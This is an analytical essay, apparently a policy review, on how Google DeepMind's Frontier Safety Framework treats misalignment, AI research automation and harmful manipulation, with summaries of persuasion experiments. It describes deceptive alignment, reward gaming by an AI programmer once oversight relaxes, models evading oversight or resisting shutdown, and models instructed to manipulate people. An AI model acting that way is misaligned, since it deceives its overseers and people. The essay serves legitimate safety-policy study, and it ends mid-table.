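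Version 2.0 contains very little about how a model might come to work against the people who run it. Shah and colleagues provide most of what Google has published on this. They divide the dangers of AI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
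- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm results from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The same power cut could come from any of the four kinds of risk. A criminal might tell an AI agent to cause it. An agent might cause it while pursuing a goal its developer never intended, knowing the developer would object. An agent might overload a line because nobody had told it the line needed maintenance. Or competing electricity companies might each rely on AI to cut spare capacity until the grid became fragile.

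Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would prevent them, which depend on who, if anyone, has bad intentions. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where safeguards have to withstand an adversary. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against it. They leave out structural risks, a much bigger category, because each may need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone.

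The definition of misalignment depends on what it means for a model to "know" that it is causing harm, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it comes from "intrinsic reasons" that the designers wouldn't endorse, meaning factors in the model or its training that the model could in principle predict. For example, if a model flatters users because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement, that is misalignment, even if the model can't explain why it does it. If a model jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the cause lies outside the model.

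This definition is much broader than anything in the Framework, since it covers flattery and biased decisions about loans. Within it, the authors single out deceptive alignment as the risk that concerns them most. They define it as a system pursuing a long-term goal that differs from what its developers want, knowing that it differs, and deliberately disempowering humans to achieve it. They describe three ingredients:

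- **Specification gaming:** training rewards something slightly different from what the developers want, and the model exploits the difference.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations.
- **Improved capability:** the model becomes able to plan towards its goals in unfamiliar situations, and to recognise that appearing aligned would serve them.

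One of the paper's examples is an AI programmer whose reward depends on how many of its changes the developers accept. It learns to aim for acceptance rather than good code. While people review its work closely, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour. Once the developers trust it and supervise it less, it can get more changes accepted by other means, and its goal begins to conflict with theirs.

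Shah and colleagues also estimate how likely each ingredient is. They expect planning ability to improve and consider specification gaming very common. They are much less sure about goal misgeneralisation, and rate the chance that it produces undesirable long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible". They had seen models learn the wrong goal, but had not yet seen one learn a wrong goal that was long-term.

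Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 95% chance of sufficient planning ability, a 90% chance that training rewards some misaligned goal, and a 1% to 30% chance that the goal becomes a harmful long-term one. If these chances are independent, the overall chance is between about 0.9% and 26%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the last step, so evidence about how models form long-term goals would do the most to settle how serious the risk is.

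The paper justifies preparedness better than version 2.0 did, because it describes a specific path to the danger and identifies the weakest step in the argument. But it treats misalignment as marginal to the Framework. It presents the Framework as the way Google puts its *misuse* strategy into practice, while the paper's strategy for misalignment consists mostly of research on training and overseeing models.

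### From exploratory to illustrative

The table shows how the status of the section changed.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment | Part of "ML R&D and Misalignment" |
| On the list of identified domains | No, a separate exploratory section | No, explicitly excluded | Yes |
| Level 1 | CCL | Illustrative CCL | Tracked Capability Level |
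| Level 2 | CCL | Illustrative CCL | Absent |
| Conditions for accepting the risk | An outline of future safety cases | None | Explicit conditions |

In their post on version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had expanded the Framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. They made this change in the section on machine learning R&D. Google weakened the section on misalignment itself and removed its outline of safety cases. It also changed how it described its proposed safeguard for Level 1, which it said in February it believed was effective and by September called "one possible mitigation".

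Google explained in a footnote that it left misalignment off the list of domains "because of its exploratory nature". This can't be the full explanation, because Google also labelled the new threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory, yet it put that domain on the list. One difference is that Google could apply its standard procedure for misuse safeguards to manipulation, but had no equivalent for Level 2. Google may have avoided explicit acceptance criteria for Level 2 because they would have committed it to a standard it didn't yet know how to meet, but it hasn't said so.

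The new name came with a small improvement. Google now described the danger as potentially misaligned agents that "can become difficult to control", rather than AI systems "purposefully" undermining control. The new wording covers an agent that resists correction only because it follows its instructions too rigidly. But the thresholds didn't change, so such an agent would still have needed stealth to reach one.

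### Machine learning research leaves the misuse group

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind still defined machine learning R&D as a misuse risk. It recommended particularly strong security for models that could speed up or automate AI development, because their uncontrolled spread could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of change. But it also wrote that these models might require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so it had probably begun to doubt that misuse was the only risk. In their April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues also listed AI research among the misuse risks, but elsewhere they discussed the possibility that a misaligned model would sabotage the research it was doing.

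In version 3.0, Google gave machine learning R&D its own section and listed three reasons for concern. Models with these capabilities may be better able to undermine human control. The capabilities may also encourage companies to deploy models more widely, which increases the risk. The third reason is misuse, which had been the only one in 2024. Outsiders could use the models to obtain or spread other powerful ones.

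Flynn and colleagues traced the misalignment risks to two features of such models. One is their potential for "undirected action". A model that can do a research team's work must be able to choose experiments, run them and respond to the results without instructions at each step. If it has acquired an unwanted goal, it could pursue that goal in many decisions before anyone checks.

The other is that companies will probably use these models to develop and deploy AI. A misaligned model that helps to train and test its successors could affect every later system, including those meant to keep AI safe. Shah and colleagues expect aligned AI systems to help align more capable ones, a process they call bootstrapping. Sabotage seriously threatens this plan because novel research is hard to verify. Rapid progress makes the problem worse by giving people less time to notice it before the next system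 arrives.

These are good reasons to think that misalignment would do more damage in a model that is good at AI research, but weaker reasons to think that such a model is more likely to be misaligned. An excellent automated researcher might have none of the unwanted goals that a mediocre one has.

In version 2.0, a company body had to approve a safety case only before a model's general release. Because of the new rationale, since version 3.0 models that reach the machine learning R&D thresholds have also needed this approval before large internal deployments. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection about internal use.

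In version 3.1, Google changed the requirement from covering "large scale" internal deployments to covering "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or to automate machine learning R&D. This is a better test because five engineers who let a model redesign the company's security systems could create more danger than 50,000 employees who use it to summarise meetings. But Google decides which uses are high-risk, and the requirement doesn't apply to further development of the model.

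Google also changed its rationale for security in version 3.0, adding that it expected faster progress to come from models integrated with research workflows rather than from a model alone. A thief with only the weights would therefore gain less, and Google used this point to argue against very expensive security at the acceleration threshold. But the more closely Google integrates a model into its own research, the more damage the model could do if it were misaligned.

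Google did partly account for AI systems as a source of harm. In version 2.0, it warned that unrestricted access to a fully automated researcher could give "an actor" capabilities far beyond the other CCLs. In version 3.0, it changed "an actor" to "an actor (or AI systems)". The passage still ends with superhuman AI "wielded by threat actors", so the older concern with misuse remains at the highest threshold.

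### How the research thresholds changed

| Version | Acceleration threshold | Automation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could fully automate AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
| 2.0 | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, with AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools |
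| 3.0 and 3.1 | Has sped up AI development, with AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

The change from a factor of three to a factor of two looks like a lower threshold, but the figures measure different things. Algorithmic progress is only one source of AI progress, and another is additional computing power. Let *s* be the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms. If a model triples the pace of that part and leaves the rest unchanged, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

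3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*.

If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress exactly doubles the overall rate, so the examples in versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe the same acceleration. If algorithms account for a third, the overall rate rises by a factor of about 1.7, and if they account for two thirds, by about 2.3. Google didn't explain the change. The version 2.0 measure is closer to what matters, because society has to adapt to AI progress as a whole.

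In version 3.0, Google removed both the number and the reference period. "Substantially" could mean 30% faster or five times faster. The missing dates may matter even more. If the pace of AI progress rose by 20% every year from its 2020–2024 level, it would be about twice that level after four years, which would meet the version 2.0 example. But if "historical rates" means the previous few years, the baseline rises too, and progress could accelerate steadily for a decade without ever being substantially faster than it had recently been.

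Google also deleted the word "can" from its definition of the acceleration threshold. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could speed up AI development or had already done so. Since version 3.0, it must have done so already. The new wording avoids arguments about hypothetical abilities, but Google can confirm that a model has reached the threshold only after the acceleration has begun, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google also has to separate the model's contribution from that of new chips, more staff or a lucky discovery, and outsiders don't have the internal data to check its conclusion.

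The automation threshold became easier to reach in one respect. A model that could do the work of a $10 million-a-year research team for $9.5 million would hardly meet version 1.0's standard of "a fraction of the cost", but it satisfies the current wording. The change is sensible because a company might choose AI researchers at equal cost if they worked faster or were available in larger numbers.

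The current wording is also more concrete. It is hard to say when a model has automated an entire "pipeline", which might include building data centres and collecting data. Google can compare a model with its own research teams much more easily. However, "any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could replace every team, so one team it couldn't replace would keep it below the threshold. If it means at least one team, a model would reach the threshold much earlier. Google doesn't say which it means in version 3.1.

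Google gained thresholds it can assess from its own experience, but it didn't have to drop the figure and the dates to get them. It could have kept "twice the 2020–2024 rate" as an example and used internal evidence to measure it.

### What version 3.1 kept and what it dropped

In version 3.1, Google turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm. The only change to the definition is that situational awareness is now the ability to "discover", rather than "work out", details of the deployment setting.

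When a model reaches this level, Google will now periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, taking into account the model's capabilities, its inclinations and the company's defences. Google must find the risk acceptable before it deploys the model externally or puts it to high-risk use internally. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards. Version 3.0 did not make any of these steps binding.

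The new rules are lighter than those for a CCL. Google doesn't have to write a safety case, recommends no particular security level, and sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. Yet in version 2.0, the same description had marked a risk of *severe* harm. If Google can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control, it is odd to assume that the harm would be less than severe.

Google's answer seems to be its "tiered approach". Misalignment risks "may begin to arise" at the TCL and may become severe at the machine learning R&D CCLs, where a misaligned model could also speed up or automate AI development. On this view, a model that can evade basic oversight but do little else could cause limited harm, for example by corrupting some data before anyone noticed.

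Under version 3.1, Google may also accept the risk and deploy a model at the TCL if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. This lets Google argue that the model isn't trying to undermine control, whereas version 2.0 required an argument that would hold even if it were.

That may be reasonable for a model with limited abilities. Ignoring good evidence about a model's inclinations would be wasteful, but such evidence is hard to get. Shah and colleagues wrote that arguments from a model's training face a significant challenge, because it is unclear how to cover all the situations a model might meet. They also thought researchers were far from certifying a model's safety by understanding its internal workings. They considered an argument from inability suitable for the models of the time, though perhaps not for much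 longer. The new option therefore allows Google to rely on the kind of argument that its own researchers had found harder to support.

Level 2 has no direct successor, and Google gives no reason for removing it. In its change log, Google says only that it incorporated misalignment into the combined domain. A plausible reason is that Level 2 fit poorly in a system based on capabilities. It depended on the failure of a particular safeguard, so a better safeguard would have moved the threshold even if models stayed the same. Some of Level 2's function survives, since Google must still consider whether its safeguards work when it assesses the remaining risk.

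Still, Level 2 identified in advance a point at which Google had no adequate response. Google also said in version 2.0 that it might put deployment "or further development" on hold if available safeguards weren't sufficient. It did not repeat this in versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.1, Google does aim to prevent the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, but the conditions on deployment don't extend to further development. Google also no longer publishes a level of deceptive ability, so readers can't ask what it will do when a model reaches that level.

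### Whether the two domains belong together

The best argument for the merger is that the same safeguards apply to both halves of the merged domain, so it makes sense to assess the risks together. These safeguards include limits on what a model can access, audits, and training the model to behave as intended. Shah and colleagues also group risks by the safeguards they need. The Framework refers readers to the part of their paper on preventing misuse for misuse risks, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer them to the part on misalignment for machine learning R&D.

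The merger also focused the Framework on AI research, where misalignment could do the most lasting damage. A misaligned model that helps to build the next generation of models could affect everyone who uses them, while one that answers customers' questions affects only those customers. Ability at AI research is easier to test than hidden intentions, so it gives Google a practical way to decide when the risk deserves stronger measures. The merger also gave misalignment a formal place in the Framework, which it had lacked for fourteen months.

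One argument against the merger is that misalignment is a reason a model might cause harm, while machine learning R&D is a kind of work it can do. Either can be dangerous without the other. A thief could misuse an obedient model that does machine learning research, and a misaligned model could cause great harm in ways unrelated to research. Google acknowledges some of this by writing that machine learning R&D may heighten misalignment, misuse and structural risks, but the domain's name mentions only misalignment.

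The more serious problem is that a model can now reach a CCL for misalignment only through its ability at AI research. A model could be very good at cyber attacks and at avoiding oversight but not good enough at research to speed up AI development. It might reach the cyber CCL, but version 3.1 requires the deployment safeguards for misuse only for external releases. While Google used the model internally, only the lighter rules of the TCL would apply to the danger that it might act on its own. Google could choose to impose stronger measures, but no threshold would require it to write a safety case.

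This gap may be small in practice, because hacking and AI research both rely heavily on programming, and a model excellent at one will often be good at the other. Google hasn't published evidence that the two abilities develop closely enough together for one threshold to cover both. Google could close the gap without undoing the merger if it added a separate CCL for models that could cause severe harm by undermining control, whatever other skill they used.

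## Harmful manipulation is added in September 2025

In version 3.0, Google added harmful manipulation to its misuse domains, alongside CBRN and cyber attack. It defined the domain as the risk that people misuse a highly manipulative model in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Google had tested its models for persuasion since 2023 but left the subject out of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

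Google called research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent", labelled the threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. But it also listed manipulation among the four domains where, based on early research, it thought severe risks might be most likely to arise. Such early research is weak support for ranking manipulation above every risk Google left off the list.

### What the threshold requires

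The domain has one CCL. Roughly, a model reaches it when it is manipulative enough to change what people think and do in important settings, with severe harm as a foreseeable result.

| Phrase | What it seems to require | What it seems to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities" | Influence that gets around a person's judgement | A model that changes minds only through honest facts and arguments |
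| "systematically and substantially change" | Reliable effects of some size | Small shifts, and occasional success with unusually vulnerable people |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Changes in what people do as well as what they think | A model that shifts opinions but not actions |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Settings that Google has already picked out as important | Everyday purchases, and any important setting that Google has not yet identified |
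| "over the course of interactions with the model" | Contact between the model and the people it influences | Propaganda that a model writes for someone else to publish |
| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Foreseeable severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Changes of mind that do little damage, and harm that would have happened anyway |

Google doesn't say how large a "substantial" change is, and version 3.0 doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. So an outsider with a model's test results couldn't tell whether the model had reached the threshold.

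The phrase about interactions may exclude the most. If a government used a model to write 100,000 fake news articles, the readers would never interact with the model, so on a plain reading the campaign wouldn't count towards the threshold, however many people it deceived. It would count if the government used the model to hold 100,000 private conversations instead.

The domain also covers only misuse, which the Framework defines in terms of "threat actors". If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking and it leads some of them to make self-destructive decisions, that isn't misuse in this sense. A misaligned model that manipulates its own overseers is also outside the domain, although the Framework's misalignment provisions might cover it.

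### The research that Google cites

In announcing version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new threshold "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into the mechanisms of manipulation by generative AI. They didn't name a paper, but the description closely fits *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Most of its 20 authors worked at Google, and one was Toby Shevlane, who had led the 2023 paper on extreme risks. The paper draws on a review of earlier research and on workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics and economics, and reports no experiment.

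El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. A model that tells a voter what a new tax would cost her household uses rational persuasion. If it falsely tells her that all her friends would despise her for supporting the tax, it manipulates her. The researchers concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for instance, may cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about his body.

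The paper also separates the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Manipulation always does process harm because it undermines a person's autonomy, even if the resulting decision is good. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still have a harmful outcome, for example if sensible diet advice leads someone to develop an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues then describe six mechanisms through which AI systems persuade, and rank them by their risk of process harm.

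| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, or to have expertise it lacks | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, making people doubt their own sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, imitating the user's manner | Intermediate |
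| Altering how choices appear | Leaving out relevant facts, framing an option as a loss | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because it can serve honest arguments as well as dishonest ones, though it also makes the other mechanisms more effective. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is not exact.

They give three reasons why generative AI changes the risk. A model can adjust its approach to each reply. A long conversation lets it move someone in steps too small to notice. And there are too many conversations for people to review.

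The CCL reflects some of this work, especially in its attention to manipulation during conversations, but "operationalizes" overstates the connection. El-Sayed and colleagues deliberately concentrated on process harm, partly because people agree more readily that it is wrong and partly because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances. Google's threshold counts only outcomes. A model that made millions of people doubt their own judgement, without much further damage, would be doing serious harm by the paper's standards but could still be below the CCL. The threshold is also narrower because it leaves out people who use AI-written text word for word to persuade others, whom the paper covers.

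The paper is a good basis for deciding what to look for in a conversation. But it doesn't estimate the total harm manipulation could cause, so it can't show that manipulation belongs beside biological weapons on a list of severe risks.

### Google's experiments with human participants

When version 3.0 came out, a Google DeepMind representative said that the company had developed new evaluations that included studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) is most likely the published version of that work. The Google team behind it includes two people who co-wrote the 2024 paper. The study expands on results that Google released with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Those results came too late to be a reason for adding the domain,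 although earlier versions of the studies may have influenced the decision.

The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered three settings that the team considered high-stakes:

- **Public policy:** participants considered a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers.
- **Finance:** they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the United States, between a stable fund and a riskier one.
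- **Health:** they chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

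Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. They could give up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment strategy, or exchange some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained at the end.)

The table shows the percentage of participants who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the promoted option, and the percentage of all participants who committed money. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

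| Setting and outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini clearly changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance, but in health it did so only when told to manipulate. It had less effect on behaviour. The difference in money was statistically significant only in finance, although Gemini also raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%. The weaker results on behaviour matter because the CCL refers to both beliefs and behaviour.

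The cards are a demanding comparison because they were persuasive material too. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards in other settings, so Gemini had less room to do better.

The team used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet asking for manipulation made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about policy, which is the most awkward finding for Google's threshold. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These correlations were exploratory and can't show that the techniques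 caused the changes.

Most of Gemini's influence on policy views may therefore have come from ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their outcome measures can't separate manipulation from persuasion, so they call the result "persuasive efficacy". But the CCL requires *manipulative* capabilities. To apply it literally, Google would have to work out how much of a model's influence comes from manipulation, which is difficult even for single messages. The model used to detect manipulative techniques was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set.

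Participants in India also responded differently from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in one country is therefore weak evidence that a model can "systematically" change minds elsewhere.

The studies provide little evidence about severe harm. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so the stakes were a few dollars. They also didn't study the manipulation of whole groups, or companionship, romance or mental health, where people may be more vulnerable. Akbulut and colleagues plausibly suggest that small harms to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society, but their experiments didn't test this.

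### Severe but slow harm

Google argues against costly security for manipulative models because the harm has "lower velocity" and society can defend itself. This seems inconsistent with including manipulation on a short list of severe risks.

The point about speed is easy to reconcile with severity. A campaign that persuaded two million parents to refuse a vaccine might take years to do its damage and still cost many lives. Slow harm gives a society time to notice and respond, so the theft of a manipulative model might be less of an emergency than the theft of one that could help to start an epidemic. (Not all manipulation is slow in this sense. If a campaign swings an election in its final week, the result may stand for years.)

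The point about social defences is harder to reconcile. The CCL depends on expected harm, and a sensible estimate of expected harm takes existing defences into account. A model therefore reaches the threshold only if those defences aren't good enough to keep expected harm below a severe level. To be consistent, Google can appeal only to defences that society would build later, once it saw the problem. That may be what Google means, since slow harm would leave time to build them. But version 3.0 doesn't name any of these defences or explain who would provide them.

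The argument made no visible difference to the security level. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for all three misuse domains.

### The EU Code of Practice

Google's research doesn't explain why the company added manipulation in September 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before version 1.0, but Google left manipulation out of that version and the next. Something else probably changed between February and September 2025. Two candidates are European regulation and Google's new tests, which measure manipulation less crudely than its earlier ones did.

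The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It names harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, and Google signed it. Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework followed about two months later.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, shows what a company following the Code might write. It lists four main systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes the last as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. METR's earlier template, based on the third draft of the Code, also included harmful manipulation, so Google could have anticipated the requirement before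 July.

Version 3.0 resembles the August 2025 edition of this template in several ways:

- Both divide risk assessment into identification, analysis and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable.
- Both call for a review at least once a year, or sooner if something undermines the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it.
- Google refers to the management of "systemic risk", the Code's term, although it otherwise writes about severe risk.
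- The name "harmful manipulation" is the same. Google's researchers had earlier tested for "persuasion and deception".

The Code may have influenced the kind of harm that the threshold measures. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In this respect the CCL is closer to European law than to the 2024 paper Google says it builds on. This is weak evidence of influence, because Google also defines its other misuse thresholds by their outcomes.

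Some evidence also counts against a purely legal explanation. The Code's list includes loss of control, but Google left misalignment off its list of domains in version 3.0. Google's threshold is narrower than the template's description, which would cover propaganda that people read without talking to a model. The company had also been studying manipulation for at least two years, so it didn't need the Code to bring the subject to its attention.

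Google hasn't said that the Code led it to add the domain, so a legal motive is an inference. Version 3.0 doesn't mention the Code, and Flynn and colleagues credited Google's own research, outside experts, and evolving best practices. It seems likely that the Code affected the domain's timing and name, while Google's research supplied the tests and some of the content.

This explanation would also account for the odd argument about security. In METR's template, a company always assesses the four main risks and selects any others based on characteristics such as their "velocity". A company that thought manipulation was slow and manageable would still have to include it. Google could have added manipulation because it had to, and expressed its doubts about the danger in its security advice. If so, the inclusion of manipulation is weaker evidence of Google's own ranking of risks than the inclusion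 of cyber attack, which Google chose before the Code existed.

### How severe could manipulation be?

AI companies have disagreed about whether manipulation belongs in their safety frameworks. Google added it in September 2025, but OpenAI had removed persuasiveness as a specific risk category earlier that year, according to Axios.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on AI persuasion. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they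 were talking to. The AI systems included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the debaters moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, ordinary people recruited online by 4.7 and the AI systems by about 13. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said. This raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, still about four points below the AI's, and the increase was not statistically significant.

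The AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

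Although this makes the AI look like a rational persuader, which would put it outside Google's threshold, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had misled them. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that a partner had lied was only 0.05. A propagandist might therefore be able to fill a conversation with falsehoods without making it much less persuasive. That would be manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it misrepresents information.

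The AI also changed behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation to 6.6 pence above the control group's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it to 21.3 pence above.

These results are a serious reason to include manipulation in the Framework. Influence campaigns and scams have always needed people to run them, and a model can replace those people while outperforming experts. It can also win over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such systems could concentrate influence among those who can afford the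 best models, or among the companies that control them. Google's threshold hardly addresses the risk from those companies, because the Framework defines misuse as something done by threat actors, not the developer.

The results also undermine some of the social defences Google might be relying on. Defences that depend on people spotting falsehoods look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Defences that restrict access, such as checking the identity of account holders on a messaging platform, look more promising because they don't require people to resist a persuasive argument.

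The main evidence on the other side is that the effects faded quickly. The team contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who responded, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effects going.

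The number of people a persuader can reach may matter more than its skill. Suppose 10 million people are about to vote, and a one-point shift in attitude gains one vote for every 100 people reached. That conversion is invented and probably generous. The table shows how many votes a campaign would gain.

| People reached | When they talk to the AI | Votes gained | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
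| 100,000 | Ten months before the vote | 1,900 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | The day before | 12,900 | 0.13% |
| 5 million | The day before | 645,000 | 6.5% |

The first two campaigns could decide only a very close election, while the third could decide many ordinary ones. But few organisations could get half an electorate to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The companies behind popular chatbots come closest to that reach, since hundreds of millions of people already use those chatbots every week.

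Manipulation could also do severe harm without reaching many people, if the target were a general deciding how to respond to a supposed attack, or an official in charge of a power grid. METR's template explicitly includes decision-makers like these, and Google's phrase "high stakes contexts" could cover them. Neither Google's experiments nor those of Hackenburg and colleagues tested this. Their participants were members of the public, who had only small sums at stake and no professional duty to check what the AI told them.

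## How version 3.1 says risks are identified, and what it leaves unexplained

Google's reasons for adding manipulation are partly a matter of inference. In version 3.1, Google at least describes how it looks for severe risks.

### The identification step

Identifying risks is the first of five steps in the risk management process that Google set out in April 2026. The company identifies risks that could stem from its models, then analyses their characteristics to decide which could be significant or severe. For each domain it selects, it develops specific scenarios and capability thresholds.

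Google says it considers a wide range of risks, using:

- the characteristics, capabilities and propensities of its models, and their affordances, meaning what their surroundings allow them to do;
- internal risk taxonomies, which are classified lists of possible harms;
- the expertise of its own staff;
- relevant outside research.

Affordances can change a risk even when the model stays the same. A model that only answers questions might give a company bad advice about its accounts, while the same model with access to the payment system could empty those accounts. Considering propensities adds harm that no user intends, which Google mostly set aside in 2024.

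Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to conduct such a search. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and work out how AI might enable it. Or they can start from what models can do and project how those capabilities might lead to harm. The first approach misses disasters nobody has imagined, and the second misses those that depend on capabilities nobody has noticed, so the Forum recommends combining them. Google doesn't say which approach it uses, and its sources of information would suit either.

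The biggest gap in version 3.1's explanation is how Google narrowed a wide range of risks to four domains. Google hasn't published its taxonomies, the candidates it considered for inclusion or the test a candidate must pass. The framework introduces the four domains with the words "As explained above", but the earlier passage mostly lists and defines them.

Google explains one decision not to add safeguards. It says that it monitors possible misuse of its models by its own employees, but that background checks and access restrictions are effective against this risk at the current misuse thresholds. Outsiders can question this argument, for instance by asking whether a background check would stop an employee whose loyalties change after joining. Google gives no comparable argument for leaving any other kind of risk off the list.

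Google is supposed to keep looking for new risks. It reviews the Framework at least once a year and may change the domains as a result. It also tries to learn from what happens after a model's release, but it mentions only incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". Those incidents should help Google improve its existing thresholds but are less likely to reveal a danger that no domain covers.

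### The claim that these risks are the most likely

Google's general reason for its list of domains has barely changed since 2024. Google says research suggests that the risks are most likely to arise in these domains.

| Version | What Google claims about the domains | Domains covered by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Future models' capabilities are most likely to pose risks here | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D |
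| 2.0 | Severe harm is most likely here | CBRN, cyber, machine learning R&D |
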